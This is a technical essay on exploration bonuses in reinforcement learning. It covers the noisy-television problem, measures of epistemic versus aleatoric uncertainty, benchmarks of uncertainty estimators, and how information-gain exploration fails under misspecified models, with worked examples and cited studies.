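The pseudorandom television is the hardest to classify. It has about 10⁷⁷ possible seeds, and for a well-designed generator nobody knows a much faster way to find the right one than trying them. A neural network would go on predicting grey forever because, although the first picture contains all the data it needs, it lacks the computation to use that data. If noise means whatever more data of the same kind wouldn't remove, these pictures are noise to the network. Yet Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe an idealised setting with deterministic outcomes in which all uncertainty is epistemic, and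 by that standard the television has no noise.

For an exploration bonus, the network's actual abilities matter more, because an agent that kept watching would learn nothing. Knowing that the pictures are deterministic could even harm the agent. If it couldn't work out the seed, it might treat every new picture as something it had yet to learn, and keep watching.

The televisions in simulated experiments were almost certainly pseudorandom, because computers usually generate random numbers that way. Treating them as noise was still reasonable, since the agents had no realistic way to recover the seed. With some weaker generators, a learner that knows the algorithm can recover the generator's internal state from its output and then predict the television, so whether the television is noise can depend on the learner.

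### Learnable but useless information

The library television has no irreducible uncertainty, and an agent learns by watching it. A perfect epistemic bonus would therefore make the agent watch the library television and ignore the random one once it knew the odds. The first pull of an untried lever has an expected information gain of 0.193 nats, which is less than the gain from each unseen channel, so an agent that always chose the largest gain would watch all million channels before pulling the lever.

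At ten channels per second, this would take a learner with perfect memory about 28 hours. A neural network would take much longer, because it would probably have to see each picture many times. It would also need to store about 2.4 gigabytes, since random pictures can't be compressed. Learning the pictures would help it predict only the television, and knowing one channel's picture wouldn't help it predict another's.

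Bhaskara and Wang's grid contains something similar on a small scale, since agents do well on that test by learning fixed patterns. The test fairly measures whether a bonus separates learnable patterns from noise, but not whether the patterns are worth learning.

A less accurate bonus could do better with the library by accident. After many unrelated channels, AMA's variance head would probably learn to predict a squared error of 0.25 per pixel on any new channel. With η = λ, AMA would then subtract the whole expected error, leaving no bonus on average for exploring the channel. This would treat learnable error as noise, as AMA does with the lamp, but it would save the agent a lot of time in the library.

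A more principled remedy is to specify what the information should be about. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) start from a decision the learner has to make and a loss that measures how bad a wrong choice is. They define uncertainty as the loss the learner expects when it makes the best choice it can, so data is valuable only if it lowers that loss. Seeing the picture on channel 5 would have no value to an agent looking for the exit of a maze. Bickford Smith and colleagues also say that collecting data to learn about the predictions that matter can be more effective than collecting it to learn about the model's parameters.

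Agents need exploration bonuses most when they rarely receive task reward, and at that point an agent may not know yet which predictions will matter. The designer could choose those predictions in advance, but would have to know a good deal about the environment the agent is supposed to explore.

### The case for keeping the distinction

For some decisions the distinction makes no difference. *Decision making with epistemic uncertainty under safety constraints* (2009) finds that the best Bayesian decision about how strongly to protect a building against earthquakes depends only on the total uncertainty and how that total varies over the building's lifetime. But an exploring agent chooses what to observe next, so it needs to predict how its uncertainty will change. Estimating the reducible part is an attempt to do this.

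In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) defend the distinction for this reason. They add that a very noisy region may be dangerous to explore as well as uninformative. One of their requirements is that epistemic uncertainty falls as an agent trains longer in the same environment.

Not every estimator meets this requirement. Charpentier and colleagues cite a proof that estimates from dropout don't concentrate as data accumulates, and write that there is no explicit evidence that estimates from ensembles do. They were writing about predictions of future reward. Pathak and colleagues had already seen disagreement within an ensemble of forward models fall almost to zero in their digit test, so the doubt about ensembles doesn't apply equally to every use of them.

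Engineers also keep the distinction while accepting that the two kinds of uncertainty mix. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, say that accurate models of both are critical for assessing reliability. They give the example of the wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from past records, so Li and colleagues count the model of that randomness as epistemic.

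A distinction that depends on the learner need not be arbitrary. Bickford Smith and colleagues define it as

reducible uncertainty = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after unlimited further data

Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data. For a given choice of these, uncertainty about the images on a pseudorandom television is reducible for the ideal learner but irreducible for the network. An agent never has unlimited data, so it has to estimate how much uncertainty unlimited data would leave.

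### Ignorance or conflict

The usual estimate of reducible uncertainty is the expected information gain, or mutual information. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that it doesn't measure what most people mean by epistemic uncertainty. They expect such a measure to be highest when the learner knows nothing. Yet for a uniform belief about a two-outcome event, mutual information gives 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty and 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. (These are the 0.193 and 0.5 nats of the unwatched two-picture television in different units.)

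Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a learner that is certain the television always shows the same picture but doesn't know which one. This learner knows more than a learner with a uniform belief. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between candidate models more than it measures ignorance.

They also object that it can change when a belief shifts without widening. They report 0.04 bits for a belief spread evenly over 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.08 bits for one spread evenly over 0.45 to 0.85. Direct calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the objection holds, but the effect in this example is much smaller than they report.

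The learner estimates aleatoric uncertainty by averaging the noise over its current beliefs, so wrong beliefs make the estimate too high or too low. In three of four image-classification tests, Wimmer and colleagues found that estimated aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as they added training data, although the images hadn't become any clearer.

These are good reasons not to read mutual information as a measure of ignorance, but weaker reasons not to use it as an exploration bonus. An agent learns everything about the television that always shows the same picture from one look, but learns little from one look under a uniform belief, so the bonus is correctly larger for the first. Wimmer and colleagues accept that the numbers are mathematically correct, and they note that the measure's original purpose in active learning, which was to choose data, differs slightly from their own.

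The order reverses if the agent looks many times. A hundred looks under a uniform belief yield about 1.9 nats of information, but the television with two possible answers can never yield more than 0.693. A bonus computed one step at a time can therefore rank two places in the wrong order for an agent with plenty of time.

In a related criticism, Bickford Smith and colleagues show that mutual information can be a poor estimate of how far predictive uncertainty will eventually fall, even for an exact Bayesian learner with the right kind of model. For the two-picture television, mutual information is 0.193 before the first look. Predictive uncertainty will eventually fall by 0.693 if the television always shows the same picture, and not at all if it is fair. The estimate is right on average over the agent's initial beliefs but wrong in both cases.

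In their experiments, choosing training data by mutual information still yielded more useful data than choosing by total entropy, even though entropy was usually the better estimate of the long-run fall. They suggest this is because mutual information tracks how much the next observation will reveal about the model's parameters, which matters more when a learner chooses data a little at a time. They don't claim that this holds in general.

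Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, respond to the critics differently. They think looking for the one measure that satisfies a list of axioms is a mistake, because the measure follows from the choice of loss. Logarithmic loss leads to mutual information, and squared error leads to the variance of the models' means. This explains why the two measures can disagree about the gauge whose candidate models have the same mean. A designer still needs another way to choose which loss an exploring agent should have.

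The argument continues, as the title of *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) suggests. Meanwhile, papers still routinely use the entropy identity, for example *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026).

### How well estimators separate the two

Even with agreed definitions, an agent still needs estimators that can tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on image classifiers. They used the entropy identity to split each classifier's total uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts, then measured the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that both parts rank the images in the same order.

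On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across all twelve methods, including ensembles. On the smaller CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45. They reduced the correlation to 0.15 by taking the two estimates from different methods. However, they had trained the epistemic one specifically to detect the type of image corruption in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was more severe.

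High correlations also appear in applications. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 between one Bayesian network's epistemic and aleatoric estimates. If a forward model's estimates were this correlated, its epistemic bonus would rank places in almost the same order as its noise estimate, and the agent would still be drawn to noise.

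But a correlation between two estimates doesn't show whether either is accurate. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy by taking the inputs from 13 real datasets and generating outcomes from known distributions over functions, with known noise. They could then calculate how uncertain an ideal learner would be and compare 17 methods with that learner on 312 regression tasks.

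| Rank correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated and true epistemic uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Estimated and true aleatoric uncertainty | 0.42 | 0.86 |

The methods were clearly better at estimating noise than at estimating ignorance, and an exploration bonus needs the estimate of ignorance. DEUP, which predicts a model's total error, was one of the two worst. The two best methods both build on Gaussian processes.

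Wizgall and colleagues found that true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty were themselves correlated, at 0.42 on average when they measured epistemic uncertainty by the ideal learner's variance. An ordinary ensemble's estimates of the two had a slightly lower correlation, 0.36. By this standard, the entanglement is less severe than the 2024 results suggested. Mucsányi co-wrote both papers, so this isn't a dispute between rival groups. But the newer benchmark covers only regression on tabular data, and ensembles may still confuse the two when they classify images.

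Wizgall and colleagues also found that the methods with the least excess correlation weren't always the most accurate. This matters for papers such as *HybridFlow* (2025), which offers low correlation between its two estimates as evidence that it separates the two kinds of uncertainty, even though an estimator that returned random numbers would also show near-zero correlation.

In a further test, which resembles an exploring agent entering a new place, Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and checked whether their epistemic estimates were higher for red wines. Most methods did well when all the wines were compared, because the reds were chemically far from the training data. They then compared only wines at a similar distance from that data. The ensemble did best, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the two methods that had led the main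 benchmark scored about 0.54. An estimator can therefore measure uncertainty well among familiar cases and still miss an unfamiliar combination of features, which an exploration bonus should reward.

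## What happens when the true dynamics lie outside the model class

Even an exact calculation of epistemic uncertainty can mislead an agent if none of its candidate models is right. The proof that information gain fades requires a prior that gives some weight to models arbitrarily close to the true dynamics, and real forward models often don't meet that requirement. A model may lack an input it needs, such as the counter on the wall beside the lamp, or it may assume the same amount of noise everywhere. Depending on the mistake, the bonus can disappear while the model is still badly wrong, or it can keep rewarding the agent for observing noise.

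### Beliefs settle on the closest available model

A Bayesian learner usually settles on one candidate model even when all its candidates are wrong. Each observation multiplies a candidate's weight by the probability the candidate assigned to that observation. After many observations, the candidate with the highest average log probability usually has nearly all the weight. That candidate also has the smallest KL divergence from the truth, since the two quantities add up to a constant. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) traces this standard result to Berk in 1966 and states it for passive learning, in which the learner doesn't control where its data come from.

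When the true dynamics lie outside the model class, the closest model in the class depends on where the data come from. An exploring agent controls what data it collects, so the exploration bonus influences which wrong model the agent learns.

Beliefs can also fail to settle on the closest model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out that the convergence theorems need stronger conditions when the model is wrong. In their example, a learner chooses among polynomials of degree 0 to 50, each with one noise variance for all x. A fair coin decides each data point. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero.

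The best available description is a flat line at zero, which even the simplest candidate can represent. Yet as the data accumulate, the learner favors polynomials of higher and higher degree and predicts poorly. This happens because of the noiseless points at x = 0, even though they lie exactly on the correct line. No single candidate can represent noise that is absent at zero and present elsewhere, but a mixture of wiggly curves can imitate it if they all pass close to zero at x = 0 and spread out elsewhere. The mixture has a better log probability score than the best single candidate, but its average prediction is much worse. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise constant, ordinary Bayesian learning worked very well.

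An agent that assumes the same noise level everywhere in a quiet maze with a noisy television makes the same kind of mistake. If its beliefs kept moving towards more complex models, the information gain from each observation might not fade as it should. This extrapolates from regression to exploration, and Grünwald and van Ommen say that even in regression, more study is needed to know whether real data behave this way. When they used one large model instead of a series of models, the learner recovered, but it needed far more data than it would with a correct model.

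### A lamp that looks like a coin

Suppose a Bayesian agent models the lamp that lights on every second press in the same way as the two-picture television, with a single parameter θ for the chance of light. Half the presses light the lamp, so the average log probability is

½ ln θ + ½ ln(1 − θ)

which is highest at θ = 0.5. The agent's belief narrows around that value, and its expected information gain falls to about 1/(2n), or 0.0005 nats after 1,000 presses.

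At θ = 0.5, the agent's uncertainty about the next press is 0.693 nats, and the agent classifies nearly all of this as irreducible. A learner that remembered the last press would have no uncertainty. The agent therefore mistakes learnable structure for noise, and it explores elsewhere because its bonus falls.

Measuring the gain after each press doesn't help. The lamp lights half the time, as the model predicts, so no single outcome is more surprising than a coin toss. The evidence against the model is in the order of the outcomes, but the agent's beliefs depend only on the count of each outcome.

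It is reasonable for the agent to stop exploring the lamp if it is stuck with this model, since further presses would teach it nothing useful. The problem is that nobody finds out that the model needs replacing, because the bonus can be near zero either when the agent has learned how the lamp works or when its model cannot represent it.

### Noise larger than the model assumes

The opposite failure can occur with the gauge whose readings equal θ plus normally distributed noise. Suppose the agent assumes a noise variance of s², but the true variance is σ². If it started with no information about θ, its belief after n readings has variance s²/n. A new reading that differs from the prediction by e moves the centre of the belief by about e/n. The information gain from that move is the squared shift divided by twice the belief's variance, or e²/(2ns²). Since e² averages about σ²,

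average measured gain ≈ σ² / (2ns²)

The expected gain, calculated before the reading, is ½ ln(1 + 1/n), or about 1/(2n), whatever the true noise is. The table compares the two when the true standard deviation σ is 10.

| | Agent assumes s = 10 | Agent assumes s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain after 1,000 readings | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Measured gain after 1,000 readings | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Expected gain, memory of 100 readings | 0.005 | 0.005 |
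| Measured gain, memory of 100 readings | 0.005 | 0.5 |

With s = 1, the agent treats every reading as ten times more precise than it is, so it mistakes ordinary scatter for strong evidence about θ. Its belief jumps one way and then back, and the agent collects a bonus for both moves.

The inflated bonus still fades if the agent remembers every reading, although it takes 100,000 readings to fall to 0.0005 nats. An agent that bases its belief on only the latest 100 readings will receive about 0.5 nats per reading for as long as it watches. That is more than the 0.35 nats it would expect from its second reading of a new gauge. The noisy-television problem therefore returns, even though the bonus is an information gain under the agent's own model.

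*VIME* measures information gain after the observation and keeps a limited pool of transitions, so it could also be vulnerable, depending on its unstated noise scale.

Estimating the noise from data solves the problem only if the estimate can vary from place to place. Caron and colleagues suggest a practical shortcut in which the agent estimates a single noise variance by maximum likelihood and keeps Bayesian beliefs only about the average dynamics. Suppose nine tenths of the data come from quiet places with a variance of 1 and one tenth from a television with a variance of 100. The single estimate is then about 10.9. If the agent learns the television and a quiet place separately, then after 1,000 visits to each, the measured gain is 0.0046 for the television and 0.00005 for the quiet place.

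The ratio of 100 is the ratio of the true noise variances. With a single noise scale, measured information gain ranks equally familiar places in the same order as prediction error. The expected gain is 0.0005 in both places, so Caron and colleagues' planner, which uses expected gain, avoids this problem.

### How the other bonuses respond

The following table applies the formulas for each bonus to the two examples. The lamp's model can't use the order of the outcomes, and the gauge is noisier than the noise level set in its model, if the model sets one.

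| Bonus | Lamp | Gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | Falls as 1/(2n) | Falls as 1/(2n) |
| Measured information gain | Falls as 1/(2n) | Falls as 1/n, but is σ²/s² times too large |
| Ensemble disagreement | Falls as 1/n | Falls as σ²/n, with no assumed noise scale |
| Error minus predicted variance, with η = λ | Averages zero once training settles | Positive until the variance head has learned the noise |
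| Learning progress | Zero once the error stops falling | Averages zero once the error stops falling |

Every bonus in the table shrinks for the lamp. An ensemble's bonus shrinks because its members all have the same limitation, and their predictions settle near one half.

Giving the members different abilities doesn't necessarily help. Suppose one of five models remembers the last press and learns to predict the lamp perfectly, while the other four stay at one half. The variance of their predictions then stays at 0.04, because those four can't learn the rule. The agent would keep pressing the button even though one of its models already predicts the lamp correctly. A Bayesian agent would avoid this by giving almost all the weight to the model that predicts well, but an ordinary ensemble weights all its members equally.

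Variance heads, like the one Mavor-Parker and colleagues use, fail differently, because they absorb the model's bias into their noise estimate. This hides the lamp's structure, but it also stops the agent from earning a bonus for errors it may be unable to reduce. If the agent subtracted only the true noise, as DEUP aims to do, it would keep receiving a bonus from the lamp forever, even if it could never learn the lamp's structure.

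A learning-progress bonus doesn't require an estimate of the noise scale, and it correctly disappears when the model can't improve. But if the model trains mostly on recent data and no single parameter setting fits both of two places, the agent may receive a bonus for alternating between them, just as it can when a model forgets.

These diagnoses come from the formulas, not from experiments with agents. The closest evidence from reinforcement learning is patchy. Savinov and Lillicrap's agent kept firing its gadget at walls, apparently because its limited model kept the prediction-error bonus from disappearing. Ma and Lee proved that a confident Bayesian agent can keep choosing a worse action indefinitely, but the problem in their example comes from the prior.

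### Choosing data with a wrong model

There is much more direct evidence from experimental design, where a learner chooses which measurements to make. One of the test problems in Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, is simple enough to work out by hand. The true relationship is

y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x² + noise

and the learner fits a straight line. The test measures how well the line predicts y for values of x spread evenly between −4 and 4.

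For a straight-line model with constant noise, expected information gain is always highest at one end of the range, because measurements far apart fix the slope most precisely. A learner that maximizes it will measure only at −4 and 4. With enough data, its line becomes y = −7 + 2x, which is right at both ends. The table shows what the learner would calculate after 100 measurements, half at each end, if it started with no information and the noise had averaged out.

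| x | True average | Fitted line | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −7 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 3 | −3 | 0.0062 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 |

The bonus is lowest in the middle, where the line is most wrong. Continuing to explore would not reveal the error, because the bonus directs the learner to measure only at the ends. An ensemble of straight lines would behave the same way, because lines that agree at both ends must also agree in the middle.

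Fitting a line to random measurements between −4 and 4 would give y = −1.67 + 2x. This line is also wrong, but its mean squared error over the range is 5.7. Choosing the most informative measurements, which are at the ends of the range, gives an error of 34.1, about six times as large.

Statisticians have long known about this danger. Sloman and colleagues cite Box and Draper's 1959 work on designs for linear regression, and credit Sugiyama in 2005 and Bach in 2006 with showing that other forms of active learning can have the same problem. Sloman and colleagues themselves studied Bayesian designs that maximise expected information gain. They ran 1,000 simulated experiments with 100 measurements each. The true curve was quadratic, and the learner fitted a line, a quadratic or a cubic.

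With the quadratic and cubic models, information gain reduced the prediction loss faster than random sampling, but both methods ended up with the same loss. With the linear model, information gain ended up with a higher loss than random sampling. The loss relative to the best possible line also tended to be larger when the linear model approximated the truth less closely.

Sloman and colleagues explain why the learner can't correct itself in this case. When the noise is known, the best next measurement in linear regression depends only on where the earlier measurements were made, not on their results. An experimenter could choose every measurement before collecting any data, so even an absurd result would not change the plan.

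In nonlinear models, earlier results do affect which data the learner collects next, but the learner can still choose poorly when its model is wrong. Sloman and colleagues simulated people who chose between accepting and refusing gambles. The learner assumed that people maximise expected utility, while the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. Over 1,000 simulations, choosing questions by information gain gave worse predictions than choosing them at random from the same 200 gambles. When the simulated people did maximise expected utility, the learner learned faster with information gain than with random questions.

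Tang and colleagues offer a bound that explains the pattern. For a learner that picks the best-fitting model from a finite set, with high probability,

test error ≤ C × (B² + a term that shrinks as 1/n + an interaction term)

B is the largest gap between the truth and the best available model. C is the largest ratio between how often a point occurs in the test and how often it occurs in the training data. If the model can represent the truth, B and the interaction term are both zero, and enough data will offset any finite C. If the model can't, C multiplies an error that more data won't remove. C is infinite for a learner that measures only at the two ends of the range, so the bound gives no guarantee.

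In their experiments with the straight line, Tang and colleagues allowed only ten measurements and averaged over 20 runs. Information gain still did worse than random sampling, by an amount that varied widely. In another test, the learner had to locate two signal sources while assuming the wrong signal strengths, and its error rose slightly as it collected more measurements.

### From experimenters to exploring agents

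These learners can measure anywhere at any time, while an exploring agent has to travel. An agent that walked from one end of the curve to the other would collect data in the middle on the way, so the line it fits would be less wrong. An exploring agent's forward model is also usually a neural network, which could learn the curve. Its misspecification is more likely to come from a missing input, too little memory or a wrong assumption about noise.

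The agent has other disadvantages. It may collect millions of transitions, each chosen partly because of earlier mistakes, and it may forget old data. An experimenter can see on a graph that a line doesn't fit, but an agent typically has only its bonus to indicate a poor fit.

Some theory connects the two settings. Tang and colleagues adapted their bound from a 2024 paper by Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy on misspecified regression with applications to reinforcement learning. The convergence theorem of Caron and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it requires the prior to cover the true dynamics.

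### Repairs and their costs

The most obvious repair is a richer model, and even a small initial weight on the right kind of model can let the agent recover quickly. Suppose the agent gives 99% of its initial belief to the coin model of the lamp and 1% to a model in which the chance of light depends on the last press. If it starts with uniform beliefs about each chance, the odds between the two models are roughly even after ten presses. After 20, they are about 320 to 1 in favour of the model with memory.

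But an agent with a richer model also takes longer to learn that real noise is random. An agent that remembers the last ten presses can distinguish 1,024 histories. If it estimates a separate chance for each, it needs about a million viewings of a fair-coin television to bring the expected information gain down to 0.0005, compared with 1,000 viewings for the coin model. The longer memory that keeps the agent interested in the lamp therefore also makes the television more attractive. Spreading the initial belief over short and long memories reduces the extra viewing, because the simplest model soon gains most of the probability when the outcomes really are random.

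Another option is to assume more noise. Sloman and colleagues raised the assumed standard deviation in their linear model from the true value of 100 to 1,000, and the disadvantage of information gain disappeared. The improvement was almost the same when they reused the measurement locations that the learner had chosen under the original assumption, so it didn't come from collecting better data.

The improvement may not have come from a better-fitting line either. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes errors less when the model assumes more noise. An error of 100 adds 0.5 nats to the loss when the assumed standard deviation is 100, but only 0.005 when it is 1,000. Less confident predictions are useful, but an agent that plans with the average prediction could still make the same mistakes.

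Assuming too much noise also weakens the incentive to explore. Suppose the agent's initial belief about a gauge and the gauge's noise both have variance 1. With the correct noise variance, the first reading has an expected gain of 0.35 nats, about 70 times the gain after 100 readings. If the agent assumes a noise variance of 100, the first reading has an expected gain of only 0.005 nats, about twice the gain after 100 readings, so the agent would hardly prefer a new gauge to a familiar one.

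Grünwald and van Ommen make beliefs change more slowly by raising the likelihood to a power η before applying Bayes' rule. Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary update, and η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, chooses η by checking how well successive beliefs predict the next data. In the polynomial example with 100 data points, SafeBayes set η to about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, it did almost as well as ordinary Bayesian learning. Choosing η by Bayesian methods didn't work, because the resulting beliefs still changed too quickly.

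For normal noise of a fixed size, using a power η is equivalent to dividing the assumed noise variance by η. The gauge with σ = 10 and s = 1 would need η = 0.01 to bring its measured gain after 1,000 readings back to 0.0005. But the same η would reduce a correctly modelled gauge's gain from 0.0005 to 0.000005, so a single power can't correct the noise scale where it is wrong without distorting it where it is right. It also wouldn't help with the lamp, where the belief would still centre on one half.

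Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, use slower or more robust updates both to learn from data and to choose it. One version gives each observation the weight

ω / √(1 + (distance from the expected value)² / c²)

where ω sets the overall learning rate and c sets how quickly the weight falls for unexpected observations. They tested their approach on four design problems, including one with a 50% chance of outliers. The robust versions often beat ordinary information gain when there were outliers. In three of the problems, using the robust approach to choose data also did better than choosing with ordinary information gain and applying the robust update afterwards.

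Robust learning can do worse when the model is right or the settings are wrong. In a drug-concentration problem with a correct model, the robust learner fell behind because it learned slowly. Under misspecification in the same problem, a learner that used only the power, set to 0.2, got worse as it collected more data. Barlas and colleagues used learning rates from 0.2 to 1 for different problems, and say that experimental design still lacks a good way to choose them. The choice is hard because researchers have to make it before they have any data.

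Another problem with these weights is that they might lead an agent to discount the observations it explores to find, which are the ones that contradict its model. If c shrinks before the learner has found the right expected value, valid observations look like outliers. Barlas and colleagues saw this in linear regression, where an earlier rule for setting c made the learner so cautious that it did worse than the ordinary method. Their replacement rule works better but has three settings of its own.

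Tang and colleagues leave the update alone and change which data the learner collects. Their first method multiplies the expected information gain by

1 − λ × (new mismatch / old mismatch)

where the mismatch measures how far the chosen measurements differ from the test distribution, before and after adding the candidate. Their second method, R-IDeA, also favours places where the current fit differs from an estimate of the best available model. The aim is to find places where the error from limited data has the same sign as the error from misspecification. New data there can't remove the misspecification, but it can reduce the error that adds to it.

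The theorem behind this extra term doesn't hold as stated, because it ignores the sign of the difference between the current fit and the best model. If the best model is 1 too high and the current fit is 10 below the best model, the difference is large enough to pass the test, but the two errors have opposite signs. The term may still help by directing the learner to places where its fit is likely to change.

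R-IDeA did best in all three main tests, but in two of them it also chose the least representative data of any method, so representative data can't explain its success in those two. With other settings it did worse than random sampling, for example when λ was 0.25 and the misspecification was severe. When Barlas and colleagues later tested it on a drug-concentration problem with other kinds of misspecification, its error was so much higher than the other methods' that they left it off the graph. Sloman and Kaski co-wrote both papers, so the later result didn't come from a rival group.

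Both methods also require a known test distribution, but an agent that hasn't yet found any reward may not have discovered which states exist.

Mixing in some random data is simpler, and Sloman and colleagues suggest it as one precaution. If the learner with the straight line took half its measurements at random, the mean squared error would fall from 34.1 to 12.8, and C in the bound would fall from infinity to 2. The error would still be more than twice the 5.7 from purely random sampling, and when its model is right, the learner would lose some of the speed it gains from informative data.

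Random data is also harder for an agent to get. An experimenter can pick a random place to measure, but an agent can only take random actions, which in a large maze mostly keep it near its starting point. Its data would represent the first few rooms much better than the rest of the maze.
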